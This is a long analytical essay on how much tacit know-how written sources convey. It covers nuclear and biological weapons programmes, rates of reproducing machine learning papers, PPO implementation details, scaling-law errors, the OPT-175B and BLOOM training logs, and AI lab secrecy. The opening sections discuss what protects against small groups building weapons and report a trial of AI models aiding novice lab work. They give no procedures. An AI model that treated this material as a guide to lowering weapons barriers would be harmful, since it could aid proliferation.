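The nuclear weapon design teams whose size is known had from several hundred to more than a thousand members, and they faced problems in chemistry, metallurgy, electronics and explosives. A small group can't save time by dividing the work among that many people. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a few people with stolen fissile material could make a crude weapon. He later signed a more cautious analysis, which concluded that the group would need members with experience in several distinct fields and could still expect substantial problems.

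In their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that nothing they found rules out a crude device made by people willing to take short cuts. South Africa's relatively small programme took some short cuts. Missing know-how probably protects best against small groups, though this is inferred from the range of skills the work demands. Nobody is known to have tried to make a crude device from stolen material, perhaps mainly because fissile material is so hard to get.

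### Skill and machines in biology

Biology has no close equivalent of fissile material, so more of the protection has to come from the need for skill. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study past biological weapons programmes, have both found that attempts to transfer such work failed when the recipients lacked know-how. Their critics reply that ready-made kits and automation are removing the need for this know-how.

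Dennis gives an example that supports the critics. At first, each laboratory using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a standard way of copying DNA, depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine that people can use with only some training. Particle accelerators followed the same pattern. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted one often had to hire somebody from Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence had invented the cyclotron. Today a company can buy an accelerator for industrial use.

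PCR, however, is a single procedure, and so many laboratories wanted it that manufacturers had a reason to automate it. Iraq had machines for many separate steps but lacked people who could make the whole sequence work. A kit can make one step routine without helping its user work out why the next one failed. The critics are probably right about common techniques, but their argument is weaker for long or unusual procedures that few people have a lawful reason to carry out.

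AI models might fill that gap by answering a novice's questions as they come up. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with help from AI models of mid-2025. The primary result did not show that the models made novices more likely to succeed. But the interval around the estimate was wide, so the trial could have missed a benefit, and stronger models have appeared since. The result is also little guide to how much the models would help trained biologists. The physicists at Livermore made a lot of progress with written sources, but they were among the best of their generation and already knew how to do research.

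## How often can an ordinary machine learning paper be reproduced from its text?

A machine learning experiment is mostly software, so it should be easier to copy than a laser or a bomb. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, measured how often he could reproduce a paper from its text alone. Between 2012 and 2017 he tried to implement the methods in 255 papers, mostly for a software library he was writing. He did not look at the authors' code, even when they had released it.

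He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims. If a paper reported an enormous gain, he accepted one of the same order of magnitude, so a 300-fold speed-up was close enough to a reported 700-fold one. If a paper reported beating rival methods, at least 90 percent of the rankings had to agree. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10 percent of the published ones. By these fairly generous rules, he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5 percent. He set himself no time limit, and one paper took him four and a half years, on and off.

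### Which papers he could reproduce

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten of them were related to success. The strongest was readability, which he defined as the number of times he had to read a paper before he had programmed the whole method. He reproduced every paper he needed to read only once. This measure is nearly circular, since a struggling reader will reread, but other features are less open to that objection. He did better with papers that gave their hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate) or had more tables. He did worse with papers that had many equations per page or concentrated on theory. The year of publication made no difference, although the oldest paper dated from 1984.

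Raff also wrote to the authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. The laser builders whom Collins interviewed had also needed to talk to someone who had done the work, though for Raff an email was usually enough. The replies may not explain the whole difference, because Raff admits that getting one may have made him try harder, and authors whose methods worked well may have been more willing to write back.

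He didn't record at the time why he failed. Looking back, he blamed unclear notation, missing steps, equations whose derivatives he had to work out himself, and unstated settings that seemed minor but made a big difference. He rarely suspected that a result was false.

These results all come from one man working on papers that interested him. Some described famous algorithms, for which he could also read lecture notes. He reproduced no papers on fairness or Bayesian methods, and he warns that he isn't an expert in every topic he tried. A specialist might have reproduced more papers, and a newcomer would almost certainly have reproduced fewer.

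### More recent counts

Raff's attempts ended in 2017, three years before GPT-3, so his figure describes an earlier period. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 30 highly cited studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, allowing 40 hours for each. They dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware, and reproduced half of the other 22 at least in part. They did not contact any authors, and they cited lack of time as a problem in 12 of the 22 attempts. Someone as patient as Raff might have reproduced some of those papers.

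In a much larger study, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check what 56,800 papers from five leading conferences disclosed, but did not rerun any experiments. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with both public code and public data rose from 11 to 64 percent. From this they estimated that the share of reproducible papers had risen from 28 to 64 percent.

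The estimate depends on two success rates from Gundersen and colleagues, 86 percent for papers with code and data and 33 percent for papers with data alone. In 2024, 64 percent of papers had both and a further 27 percent had only data, so the sum is

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The resemblance to Raff's 63.5 percent is a coincidence, because Raff worked without the authors' code. The two success rates (six of seven papers and five of 15) also come from just 22 papers, all at least eight years old by 2024. Coakley and colleagues show convincingly that authors now share more, but the second 64 percent is not a measurement.

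### Why a small detail can decide a result

The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from scores for its own actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the program's chance choices, such as its starting weights. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the group averages differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Every paper they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018). A reader could therefore follow such a paper's method exactly and still conclude that the reproduction had failed.

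Henderson and colleagues also compared three public programs for that algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). With the same settings and robot, the programs reached average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. Their code differed in ways that publications often don't mention.

In 2017 OpenAI published a simpler successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Both methods try to stop the agent from changing its behaviour too much at once. Let r be the probability that the updated agent gives to an action, divided by the probability it gave before, and let A measure how much better than expected the action turned out. PPO adjusts the agent to increase

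min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r within a narrow band around 1. Once r has left the band in the direction that A favours, pushing it further gains nothing.

Researchers widely credited this clipping for PPO's success. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine other changes in OpenAI's program that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the program rescaled the rewards, cut off extreme observations and lowered the learning rate as training went on. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents by both methods, with and without such changes, on three simulated robots.

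| Robot | TRPO, core method | TRPO with extras | PPO, core method | PPO with extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

On each robot, the largest effect of the extras was roughly two to four times that of switching methods. Once tuned, PPO without clipping often did as well as the standard version. Someone who implemented only the central idea of the PPO paper would have missed most of the improvement and found no reason in the paper to look elsewhere.

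Other researchers later wrote down the missing details. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists 13 that apply to every task and 24 for particular kinds of task, such as Atari games and robotics. One is a small constant in the optimiser, which OpenAI set to 0.00001, although a common software default is 0.00000001. The constant is not in the original paper, and OpenAI's program had no setting for changing it. Three versions of OpenAI's own code scored about 275, 114 and 409 on the game Breakout. Two public libraries that closely followed the last of these both scored about 400, so copying the details seems to work.

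The 37 items on the list do not all matter equally. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) asserts that leaving out any of them materially changes the results. That is probably too strong, since the list cites an experiment in which one item, a way of rescaling the agent's estimates, had little effect. The survey also describes a study of 250,000 agents in which three choices accounted for most of the variation, but a reader in 2017 would have had difficulty knowing which three.

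Reinforcement learning is unusually sensitive to implementation details, because the agent's behaviour determines the data it learns from next. But developers have also used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train language models on human judgements. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces OpenAI's 2020 work that used this method to train models to summarise text, and lists the implementation details that made the reproduction succeed. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still states that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

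### Two scaling laws that disagreed

Small details also misled the people deciding how large to make language models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a law for dividing a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published another. Each can be written as

N ∝ Cᵃ

where N is the best number of parameters and C is the computing budget. Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, the number of training tokens D grows as C to the power 1 − a.

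OpenAI's experiments gave an exponent a of 0.88, and DeepMind's gave 0.5. With ten times the computing, OpenAI's law recommends a model 7.6 times as large and only 1.3 times as much text, while DeepMind's recommends about 3.2 times as much of both. (OpenAI also gave an adjusted exponent of 0.73, which is still well above DeepMind's.) OpenAI used its law to help choose the size of GPT-3, which had fewer than two tokens of training text per parameter. DeepMind tested its law by training Chinchilla, which had about 22 tokens per parameter and outperformed larger models that had used similar amounts of computing.

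Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked out why the laws differed. They first reproduced OpenAI's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one thing at a time. The investigation took more than 900 training runs. The exponent fell as follows on one of their two datasets, and the figures for the other were nearly the same.

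| Step | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's approach, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.706 |
| Fit the warm-up to the model's size | 0.602 |
| Also lower the learning rate over each run | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.497 |

When Kaplan's team counted computation, it left out the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a prediction. This understated the computation by about 10 percent for the larger models but by about 90 percent for the smallest, which changed the slope of the curve.

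The second correction concerns the warm-up, the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team used the same warm-up of about 1.57 billion tokens for every model. Small models with small computing budgets were still warming up when they should have been finishing, so they needed more text than they would have with a shorter warm-up. This did not affect training runs with larger budgets, so the best model size seemed to rise very steeply with the computing budget.

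The last correction involved the batch size, the learning rate and an optimiser setting called β₂. A batch of about half a million tokens left the small models only a few hundred steps of training, which is probably too few. DeepMind had suspected that the cause was OpenAI's failure to lower the learning rate to suit the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that this adjustment had little effect on the exponent, and they matched DeepMind's law without it.

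These corrections improved the small models a great deal and the larger ones only slightly. Teams use scaling laws to extrapolate from small models to large ones, so an error that mostly affects the small models can still lead them to choose the wrong size for a large training run.

Most of the relevant information had been in print since 2020. OpenAI's paper included the warm-up and the rule for counting layers, and one of its graphs showed models reaching their best size before the warm-up ended. OpenAI's researchers had also noticed the batch-size problem and tried to correct for it. This is much closer to what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge than to withholding, since the researchers did not know how much these choices mattered and were misled themselves. A rival who had hired the whole team would probably have been misled too. Several other developers followed the team's advice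 and also trained models that were too large for the amount of text.

Porian and colleagues used small models and a newer design than OpenAI's, so they did not repeat the original experiment exactly. Critics have also faulted DeepMind's law for wide error margins and disagreements among its three methods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately added errors to the model sizes behind the law and found that its main results held even when the errors were sizable.

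### What released code changes

Raff found no significant link between whether authors released their code and whether he could reproduce their paper (p = 0.213), while Gundersen and colleagues found a large one. The results are compatible because Raff never used the code. He tested whether authors who release code also write clearer papers, and apparently they don't. Gundersen and colleagues ran the code, which supplied details missing from the papers and helped even when it was badly documented or incomplete. Their most common complaint about the papers themselves was an ambiguous description of how to implement the method or the experiment.

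With so few papers, the size of this benefit is very uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from about 49 to 97 percent for papers with code and data, and from about 15 to 58 percent for papers with data alone. I expect code to help most when a reader is short of time, but the study can't separate this effect from other differences between the papers.

Code can also fail to run. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to run the code behind 601 computer science papers, which worked for only 48.3 percent. Code that runs may still not produce the published number. When AI agents tried to reproduce claims from prominent machine learning papers for *PaperDoctor* (2026), 132 of 167 plans ran but only 19 matched the published result. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports that people who get an experiment working often leave their solutions in conversations or command histories, so the next person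 has to start again. *Position* (2026), a paper on making results easier to verify, still describes unreleased code or data as the more prominent obstacle.

Publishing code seems to help a result spread as well as making it easier to repeat. Kang (2024), in *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences*, compared about 20,000 machine learning papers that had public code with papers on similar topics that had none. After their first code appeared, the papers with code gained about 20 percent more citations a month. The popularity of a paper's software framework also affected the rate. However, citations are only a rough sign of use, and authors who publish code may promote their work harder.

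None of these rates is a good guide to a paper like GPT-3's. Raff never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one. He suggests that cluster software was immature or that authors left out how they had organised their clusters, but he lacked the evidence to tell which.

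## What do the public logs of OPT-175B and BLOOM show?

Raff kept no record of why he failed on papers that needed a computing cluster, but two teams that trained models the size of GPT-3 published records of their own failures. A group at Meta trained OPT-175B between November 2021 and January 2022. BigScience, the international collaboration behind BLOOM, spent several months of 2021 on trial runs that failed, and started training the final model in March 2022.

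*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) is an ordinary research paper on Meta's model, with less than a page on what went wrong. Meta also released a 114-page logbook, in which the engineers on duty noted failures, restarts and changes of plan as they happened. Meta's announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, lists the logbook under responsible publication. nharada, a commenter on Hacker News, called the logbook "the true secret sauce", because tricks like those in it are rarely published.

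### Two months on 992 chips

Meta gave the project five engineers and about 1,000 GPUs for three months, according to *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), a set of notes on a workshop where Susan Zhang spoke about the run. The engineers had calculated that uninterrupted training would take about 33 days, which seemed to leave two months for design and tuning. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. They began with settings from other work at their laboratory, moved towards those in the GPT-3 paper, and often undid their changes.

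The course text *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, which draws on the logbook, adds that a bug in the code for splitting calculations between chips had spoiled some of these early runs. The eleventh run was the first serious attempt at the full model. The team watched it for a while, then abandoned it for a twelfth, which they managed closely until the end.

Machines failed throughout the OPT-175B run. Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 times when someone had to pause the run, test the machines, remove the faulty ones and restart from the last checkpoint. They replaced over 100 machines, and from this they estimate that the software restarted the run by itself at least 70 more times. The run used 992 chips, which would fill 124 machines at the usual eight chips each, so the team made almost as many replacements as it had machines in use.

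The log entries are terse, such as "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" (a node is a single machine) and "We need to swap out 68." In one entry, which a Hacker News reader picked out, the engineers wrote that the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while trying to add more spare machines. The engineers also reminded one another that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour.

The total computation gives a rough idea of how much time they lost. The finished run took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, and each chip reached up to 147 trillion a second. If all 1,024 of the team's chips had worked without a break, the run would have needed

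T = 4.3 × 10²³ / (1,024 × 147 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 33 days

The run actually lasted 63 days by the published dates, or 56 by Zhang's count, so it was making lasting progress for only 52 to 59 percent of the time. This outside estimate is probably a little low, because the paper gives 992 chips rather than 1,024, and 147 trillion FLOPs a second was the team's best speed rather than their average. At the team's price, the other 23 to 30 days cost between $1.4 million and $1.8 million. While the run was working, it used its chips well. An Nvidia A100 has a theoretical speed of 312 trillion FLOPs a second, so hardware utilisation reached 47 percent.

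Broken machines account for only part of the lost time. The engineers also threw away work when the loss diverged.

### How a run diverges

The loss of a large model often jumps during training. If it soon falls back to where it was, engineers call the jump a spike and usually carry on. If it keeps rising or never fully recovers, they call it a loss divergence and have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

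Some of the trouble comes from how chips store numbers. Zhang and colleagues kept the model's weights in FP16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number. One bit gives the sign, five set the size and ten hold the digits, so the largest value is 65,504, and a product such as 256 × 256 (65,536) overflows. Anything much smaller than 0.00000006 becomes zero, and many of the corrections the optimiser has to make are that small.

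Loss scaling is the usual remedy. Before working out the corrections, the software multiplies the loss L by a large factor S, so that each correction comes out S times as large:

∂(S × L)/∂w = S × ∂L/∂w

Here w is any one parameter. The software divides the correction by S before it changes w. With dynamic loss scaling, which the OPT team used, the software also raises S as long as no correction overflows. When one does, it skips that step and lowers S.

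This works badly if the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, start to grow. The corrections overflow, the software lowers S, the next batch overflows as well, and S falls again. Eventually S is so small that small corrections round to zero, which S was meant to prevent. Zhang and colleagues saw the loss diverge, S crash to zero and the activations in the last layer rise sharply at the same time. They describe this only as a correlation. A collapsing S is a useful warning, but it doesn't explain why the activations grew.

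To recover the run, the engineers looked for an earlier checkpoint where S was still at least 1.0 and after which the activations shrank. They loaded it, lowered the learning rate and resumed training. They had planned for the learning rate to fall steadily after the warm-up, but these interventions made it change much more irregularly.

Early in the run they also tightened gradient clipping, which caps the overall size of each update. If g is the list of all the corrections, ‖g‖ its length and c the cap, the software replaces g with

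g × min(1, c / ‖g‖)

The team lowered c from 1.0 to 0.3 and found that the run became more stable.

Other remedies had mixed results. The engineers switched from AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, to plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses the same step size for all of them. Progress soon stalled, so they switched back. Resetting S by hand rescued the run from some divergences but not others. A newer version of Nvidia's training software slowed the growth of the activations and made the run faster. The engineers had also replaced a function inside each layer with a simpler one, ReLU. The blog post *lessons from opt logbook* explains that they could not get a smoother alternative to work well with 16-bit numbers.

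Much of this was guesswork. Teague reports that the team had no formal process for experiments and settled most questions by debate. Training cost $2,500 an hour, so the team couldn't afford to repeat the same bad stretch five times to see which fix had worked. A typical fix also changed both the starting point and the learning rate, which made their effects hard to separate. Lowering the learning rate is the best-supported fix, because the model's error on text kept out of the training data clearly responded to it. Size alone can't explain the instability, since a sister model with 66 billion parameters was even less stable.

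The GPT-3 paper might have helped the team avoid some of this. Brown and colleagues list a peak learning rate of 0.00006 for their largest model, while Zhang and colleagues chose 0.00012 for a model with the same depth and width. But BigScience tried 0.00006 on a smaller model, which also diverged.

### What BigScience learned from its failures

BigScience had already trained a model with 13 billion parameters. Its loss spiked often, sometimes enormously, but always recovered quickly. The next trial model had 104 billion parameters, and its loss did not recover. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) shows the loss curves of several attempts. Each restart made a little progress before the loss diverged again. Hugging Face says the team spent several months on this model and considers it a complete failure, though an instructive one.

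A scaling law would not have warned the team. BigScience fitted one to its models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters:

L ≈ 3.01 × C^(−0.046)

With this exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10 percent. The smaller models followed the curve closely. Such a curve predicts how low the loss will go if a run succeeds, but not whether it will succeed, and small models can be a poor guide to that.

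One obstacle was the size of the random numbers with which the model started. According to *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, the trials could not get past the first few thousand steps until the team realised that the default in Nvidia's software was much too large. The default set the standard deviation of the starting weights, σ, to 0.02. Each number that a layer produces is a sum of as many terms as the layer is wide, so wider layers need smaller weights. For a layer of width N, and ignoring the steps that rescale its output, the spread of the numbers passing through grows by a factor of about

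σ × √N

The trial model was 11,600 wide, which gives 0.02 × 107.7 ≈ 2.2, so the spread more than doubled at each such layer. The team switched to a rule from an earlier paper, σ = √(2 / 5N), which gives 0.00587 and a factor of 0.63. Nvidia and Microsoft had used a slightly smaller value, σ = √(1 / 3N), for a model with 530 billion parameters. BLOOM's layers are 14,336 wide, according to BigScience (2022), and for them this second rule gives

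σ = √(1 / (3 × 14,336)) = √0.00002325 ≈ 0.00482

That is about a quarter of the default. For the smallest OPT model, which is 768 wide, the same rule gives 0.0208, close to the default of 0.02. An engineer who worked only with small models could therefore have used the default for years without learning that the right value depends on the width. Collins would call this unrecognised knowledge. The OPT team avoided the problem by taking its value, 0.006, from the same Nvidia software's example script for a model of GPT-3's size.

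Hugging Face attributes much of the remaining trouble to FP16. For the final model, BigScience used BF16, another 16-bit format, which has eight bits for a number's size and seven for its digits. BF16 covers about the same range as the ordinary 32-bit format, so overflow is hardly a concern, but it is less precise than FP16. Just above 1, neighbouring values are 1/128 apart in BF16 and 1/1,024 apart in FP16. The lower precision does little harm because training consists of many small corrections, and later ones make up for errors in earlier ones. The optimiser also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights and updates that.

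The engineers behind the 530-billion-parameter model gave BigScience the same advice about FP16. The GPT-3 paper could not have given that advice, because OpenAI's V100 chips did not support BF16. Meta's A100s did, but its engineers used FP16, which Teague's notes describe as an oversight. Meta's staff were experienced, but they missed something that people at two other companies already knew.

BigScience also added a layer normalisation to the embedding, the first layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The normalisation rescales each list to a standard spread, so that unusually large values don't pass into the rest of the model. The team got the idea while trying out someone else's software library, whose embedding layer included this step. The normalisation helped a great deal against the kind of spike from which the trial model never recovered, but it has its own weights,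 so engineers can't add it to a run that is already under way. Ai2's later *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* also identifies the embedding as a possible source of instability in the OLMo model, because the embedding's values had shrunk during training.

The final model also had much cleaner training text. Bekman and Foreman credit the number format, the cleaner text and the embedding step with making "all the difference". Since the team introduced all three in the same run, nobody can say how much each contributed or whether two would have been enough.

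Bekman and Foreman report that BLOOM's loss spiked only once during the final run and that the model recovered within 200 steps. Bekman worked on BLOOM himself, and Hugging Face also describes the run as relatively smooth. Some later summaries say that BLOOM's loss spiked frequently, but they have probably confused the final run with the trials, in which the loss did spike frequently.

### What a paper could have told them

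The table sorts the main problems of both teams by whether earlier authors could have helped.

| Kind of problem | Examples from OPT and BLOOM |
|---|---|
| A paper could have warned of it | Overflow in FP16, starting weights that are too large, an embedding without normalisation, junk in the training text |
| Specific to one cluster | Failing machines, a provider that deletes the cluster, faults in the team's own code |
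| Needs judgement | Whether a spike will pass, which checkpoint to return to, how far to lower the learning rate, when to abandon a run |

BigScience seems to have lost the most time to problems that a paper could have warned about. They delayed the team for months, but the solutions can be described in a paragraph, and the final run went smoothly once the team had applied them. Few of the solutions look like secrets. Some people at Nvidia and Microsoft knew part of the answer and shared it when BigScience contacted them, much as the laser builders helped those who telephoned.

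Zhang and colleagues put several such warnings into their own paper. They state the standard deviation of their starting weights and report dropping parts of a public text collection because those parts made the corrections spike. They had seen this in a model with only 1.3 billion parameters, so a reader could check it with little compute. They also report that they used FP16, but not that this was a mistake, which Zhang's audience learned seven months after the paper came out.

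Readers can't learn from a paper which machine will fail next, but they can learn to keep spare machines, save checkpoints often and use software that restarts the run automatically. BigScience kept 32 spare chips in addition to the 384 in use. Meta later automated much of what the OPT engineers had done by hand.

 

When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 newer chips, it counted 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unplanned, or roughly one every three hours, and software handled about 99 percent of them. OPT-175B had about one hardware failure per 14,000 chip-hours, while Llama 3 had about one unplanned stop per 50,000. Better chips may explain some of the improvement, but a team restarting by hand could hardly have kept up with eight stops a day.

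Judgement is harder to pass on, partly because experienced teams disagree about what causes spikes. Google's engineers found that spikes in PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, seemed to coincide with particular batches of text, so they returned to an earlier checkpoint and skipped those batches. Bekman and Foreman also suspect bad text, but warn that the batch just before a spike usually looks normal because the trouble often starts many steps earlier. BigScience tried both skipping text and changing the random seed, but a new seed usually just moved the problem elsewhere.

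*ML Engineering* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) lists training runs with public logs, including that of GLM-130B, a Chinese model from the same period. The model's loss spiked more and more often as training went on. Only some of the spikes passed, and an engineer watching one begin cannot tell for sure whether it will.

Teams can turn some of this judgement into rules. Within two months, the OPT engineers had worked out a rule for which checkpoints were safe to restart from. But the rules are incomplete. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing* reports that spikes still occurred when a team trained an open model with 32 billion parameters more than two years after Meta released its logbook. The team asked people elsewhere, and many said that a spike was fine if the model recovered quickly. The team's own experience suggested the same, but it still tried tighter clipping and skipped steps with unusual losses.

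## Is the missing knowledge unwritable, withheld, or by now public?

The Marin engineers had to ask around about loss spikes because nobody had published a dependable rule. Know-how can be missing from the literature because nobody can state it, because nobody has noticed that it matters, or because a developer withholds it. Collins's classification is finer, but this rough one gives some idea of how long the knowledge will stay unpublished. A developer can publish withheld knowledge at any time, and an employee can leave with it. Engineers may carry unnoticed knowledge with them in their habits, but no outsider can ask for it, and it stays unpublished until somebody runs an experiment that shows it matters. Knowledge that nobody can state spreads only as fast as people can train one another.

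An outsider can sometimes work out why knowledge is missing from a paper. If the authors can answer a reader's question by email, they could have put the answer in the paper. If they made the same mistake as their readers, as Kaplan's team did with its warm-up, they had not noticed the problem. If a company has the answer in an internal document, the company is withholding it.

### Sorting the main areas of practice

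The table lists five areas of know-how behind a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) and the main reason papers lack each one. These are judgements from scattered evidence, and most areas include some knowledge that is unwritable, some that is withheld and some that is now public.

| Area | Main reason for its absence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Withheld | Developers already have their filters and source lists as code and text |
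| Settings that carry over from small models to large ones | Unnoticed at first, now partly public | Kaplan's warm-up, BigScience's starting weights |
| Cluster reliability | Largely public, apart from each company's own hardware and software | Free restart tools, but also thousands of internal pages at Google |
| Post-training | Withheld | Companies go to court over it |
| Choice of experiments | Hard to state | OPT's engineers settled most questions by debate |

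Developers select training data with code, so their knowledge of what they selected is explicit from the start. OpenAI knew which books were in "Books1" but did not list them. Competition is one motive for withholding such details, and fear of copyright suits may be another. However, developers often can't explain why one data mix works better than another. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a course lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a 2-billion-parameter model whose engineers changed the data mix twice over 7.77 trillion tokens. The loss dropped each time. Readers could copy the schedule, but they can't tell from the drop alone whether the model improved or the new text was simply easier to predict.

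The same lecture shows that settings chosen in small runs can fail in larger ones. Foreman compared four optimisers on 2-billion-parameter models. With batches of 48 passages, Muon had the lowest loss after 1,000 steps (3.56) and SophiaG the highest (4.72). In much longer runs with batches of 6,144, SophiaG did best and Muon diverged after about 1.1 trillion tokens. Readers given only the small comparison, even in a complete and honest report, would have chosen the wrong optimiser for the longer runs.

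Researchers have since codified part of this. Greg Yang and colleagues, at Microsoft and OpenAI, published a set of scaling rules called μP in 2022. For most of a model's weights, and with the usual kind of optimiser, the learning rate η should shrink as the layers get wider:

η = η₀ × N₀ / N

Here η₀ is the best rate found on a small model of width N₀, and N is the width of the large one. A rate of 0.01 at width 256 becomes about 0.00028 at width 9,216. The rule adjusts for width, and it may still fail if the batch size changes a lot.

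Choosing experiments is probably closest to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge. Researchers have to decide which of many ideas to test, and when to trust a gain that has appeared only in a small model. The weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed took five years or more to learn to make similar judgements about their computer programs. Some of this knowledge could be written down, but few laboratories list the ideas they tried and dropped. DeepSeek did so briefly in its 2025 report on R1, a model trained to reason at length.

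### What the laboratories keep back

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) is the best-known case of withholding. The GPT-3 paper had a table of model sizes and settings, but in the GPT-4 report OpenAI declined to give further details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI could have put this information in writing, since a parameter count fits on one line and the company planned to share more details with outsiders who could advise it on what to publish.

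In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI disclosed that it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Such predictions require settings that carry over reliably from small models to large ones. Readers learned that this kind of prediction was possible, but not how OpenAI had made it work.

Other laboratories became more secretive at about the same time. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that staff at the top AI companies were being told to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford, told him that big companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

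In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. The report drew on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the article, in which a researcher says they could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design behind GPT-3 and nearly every later language model.

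Counts of papers are weaker evidence. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* describes a study, led by Stanford's John Ioannidis, of 317 AI companies valued at over $1 billion. It found that 166 of them had never led a published paper, and that only eight researchers at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, had written five or more papers. The study is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and many of the companies presumably build their products on other firms' models and so have no training secrets to keep. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) relays a more relevant finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, that the most advanced models are now the least transparent and that their developers disclose little about training.

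Withholding now also affects people the laboratories let in. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that outside evaluators working inside their offices could publish independently. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators published, partly because an evaluator might carry secrets to a rival. One proposal was for laboratory staff to watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve whole reports. Another source told Reuters that the information a company guards most closely can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

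### What leaves with the staff

A company can withhold a document more easily than it can stop an engineer from changing jobs. Some researchers have received offers worth nine figures over several years, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025). A new employee brings all three kinds of missing knowledge, including habits that nobody thought to mention. Google DeepMind has responded with contracts that keep some departing employees out of the industry for up to a year, as TechRepublic reported in *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). The six-month embargo and the one-year wait roughly indicate how long the company expects its know-how to stay valuable.

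In California, where many of the other laboratories are, public policy is strongly against such contracts. Lawyers told Schliep (2026), in *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, that companies there and elsewhere have turned to trade-secret suits instead, partly because other kinds of intellectual property give AI technology little protection.

The most instructive case so far is the suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought against OpenAI. It alleged that eight xAI engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and that two of them had taken source code or other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, writing that it "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

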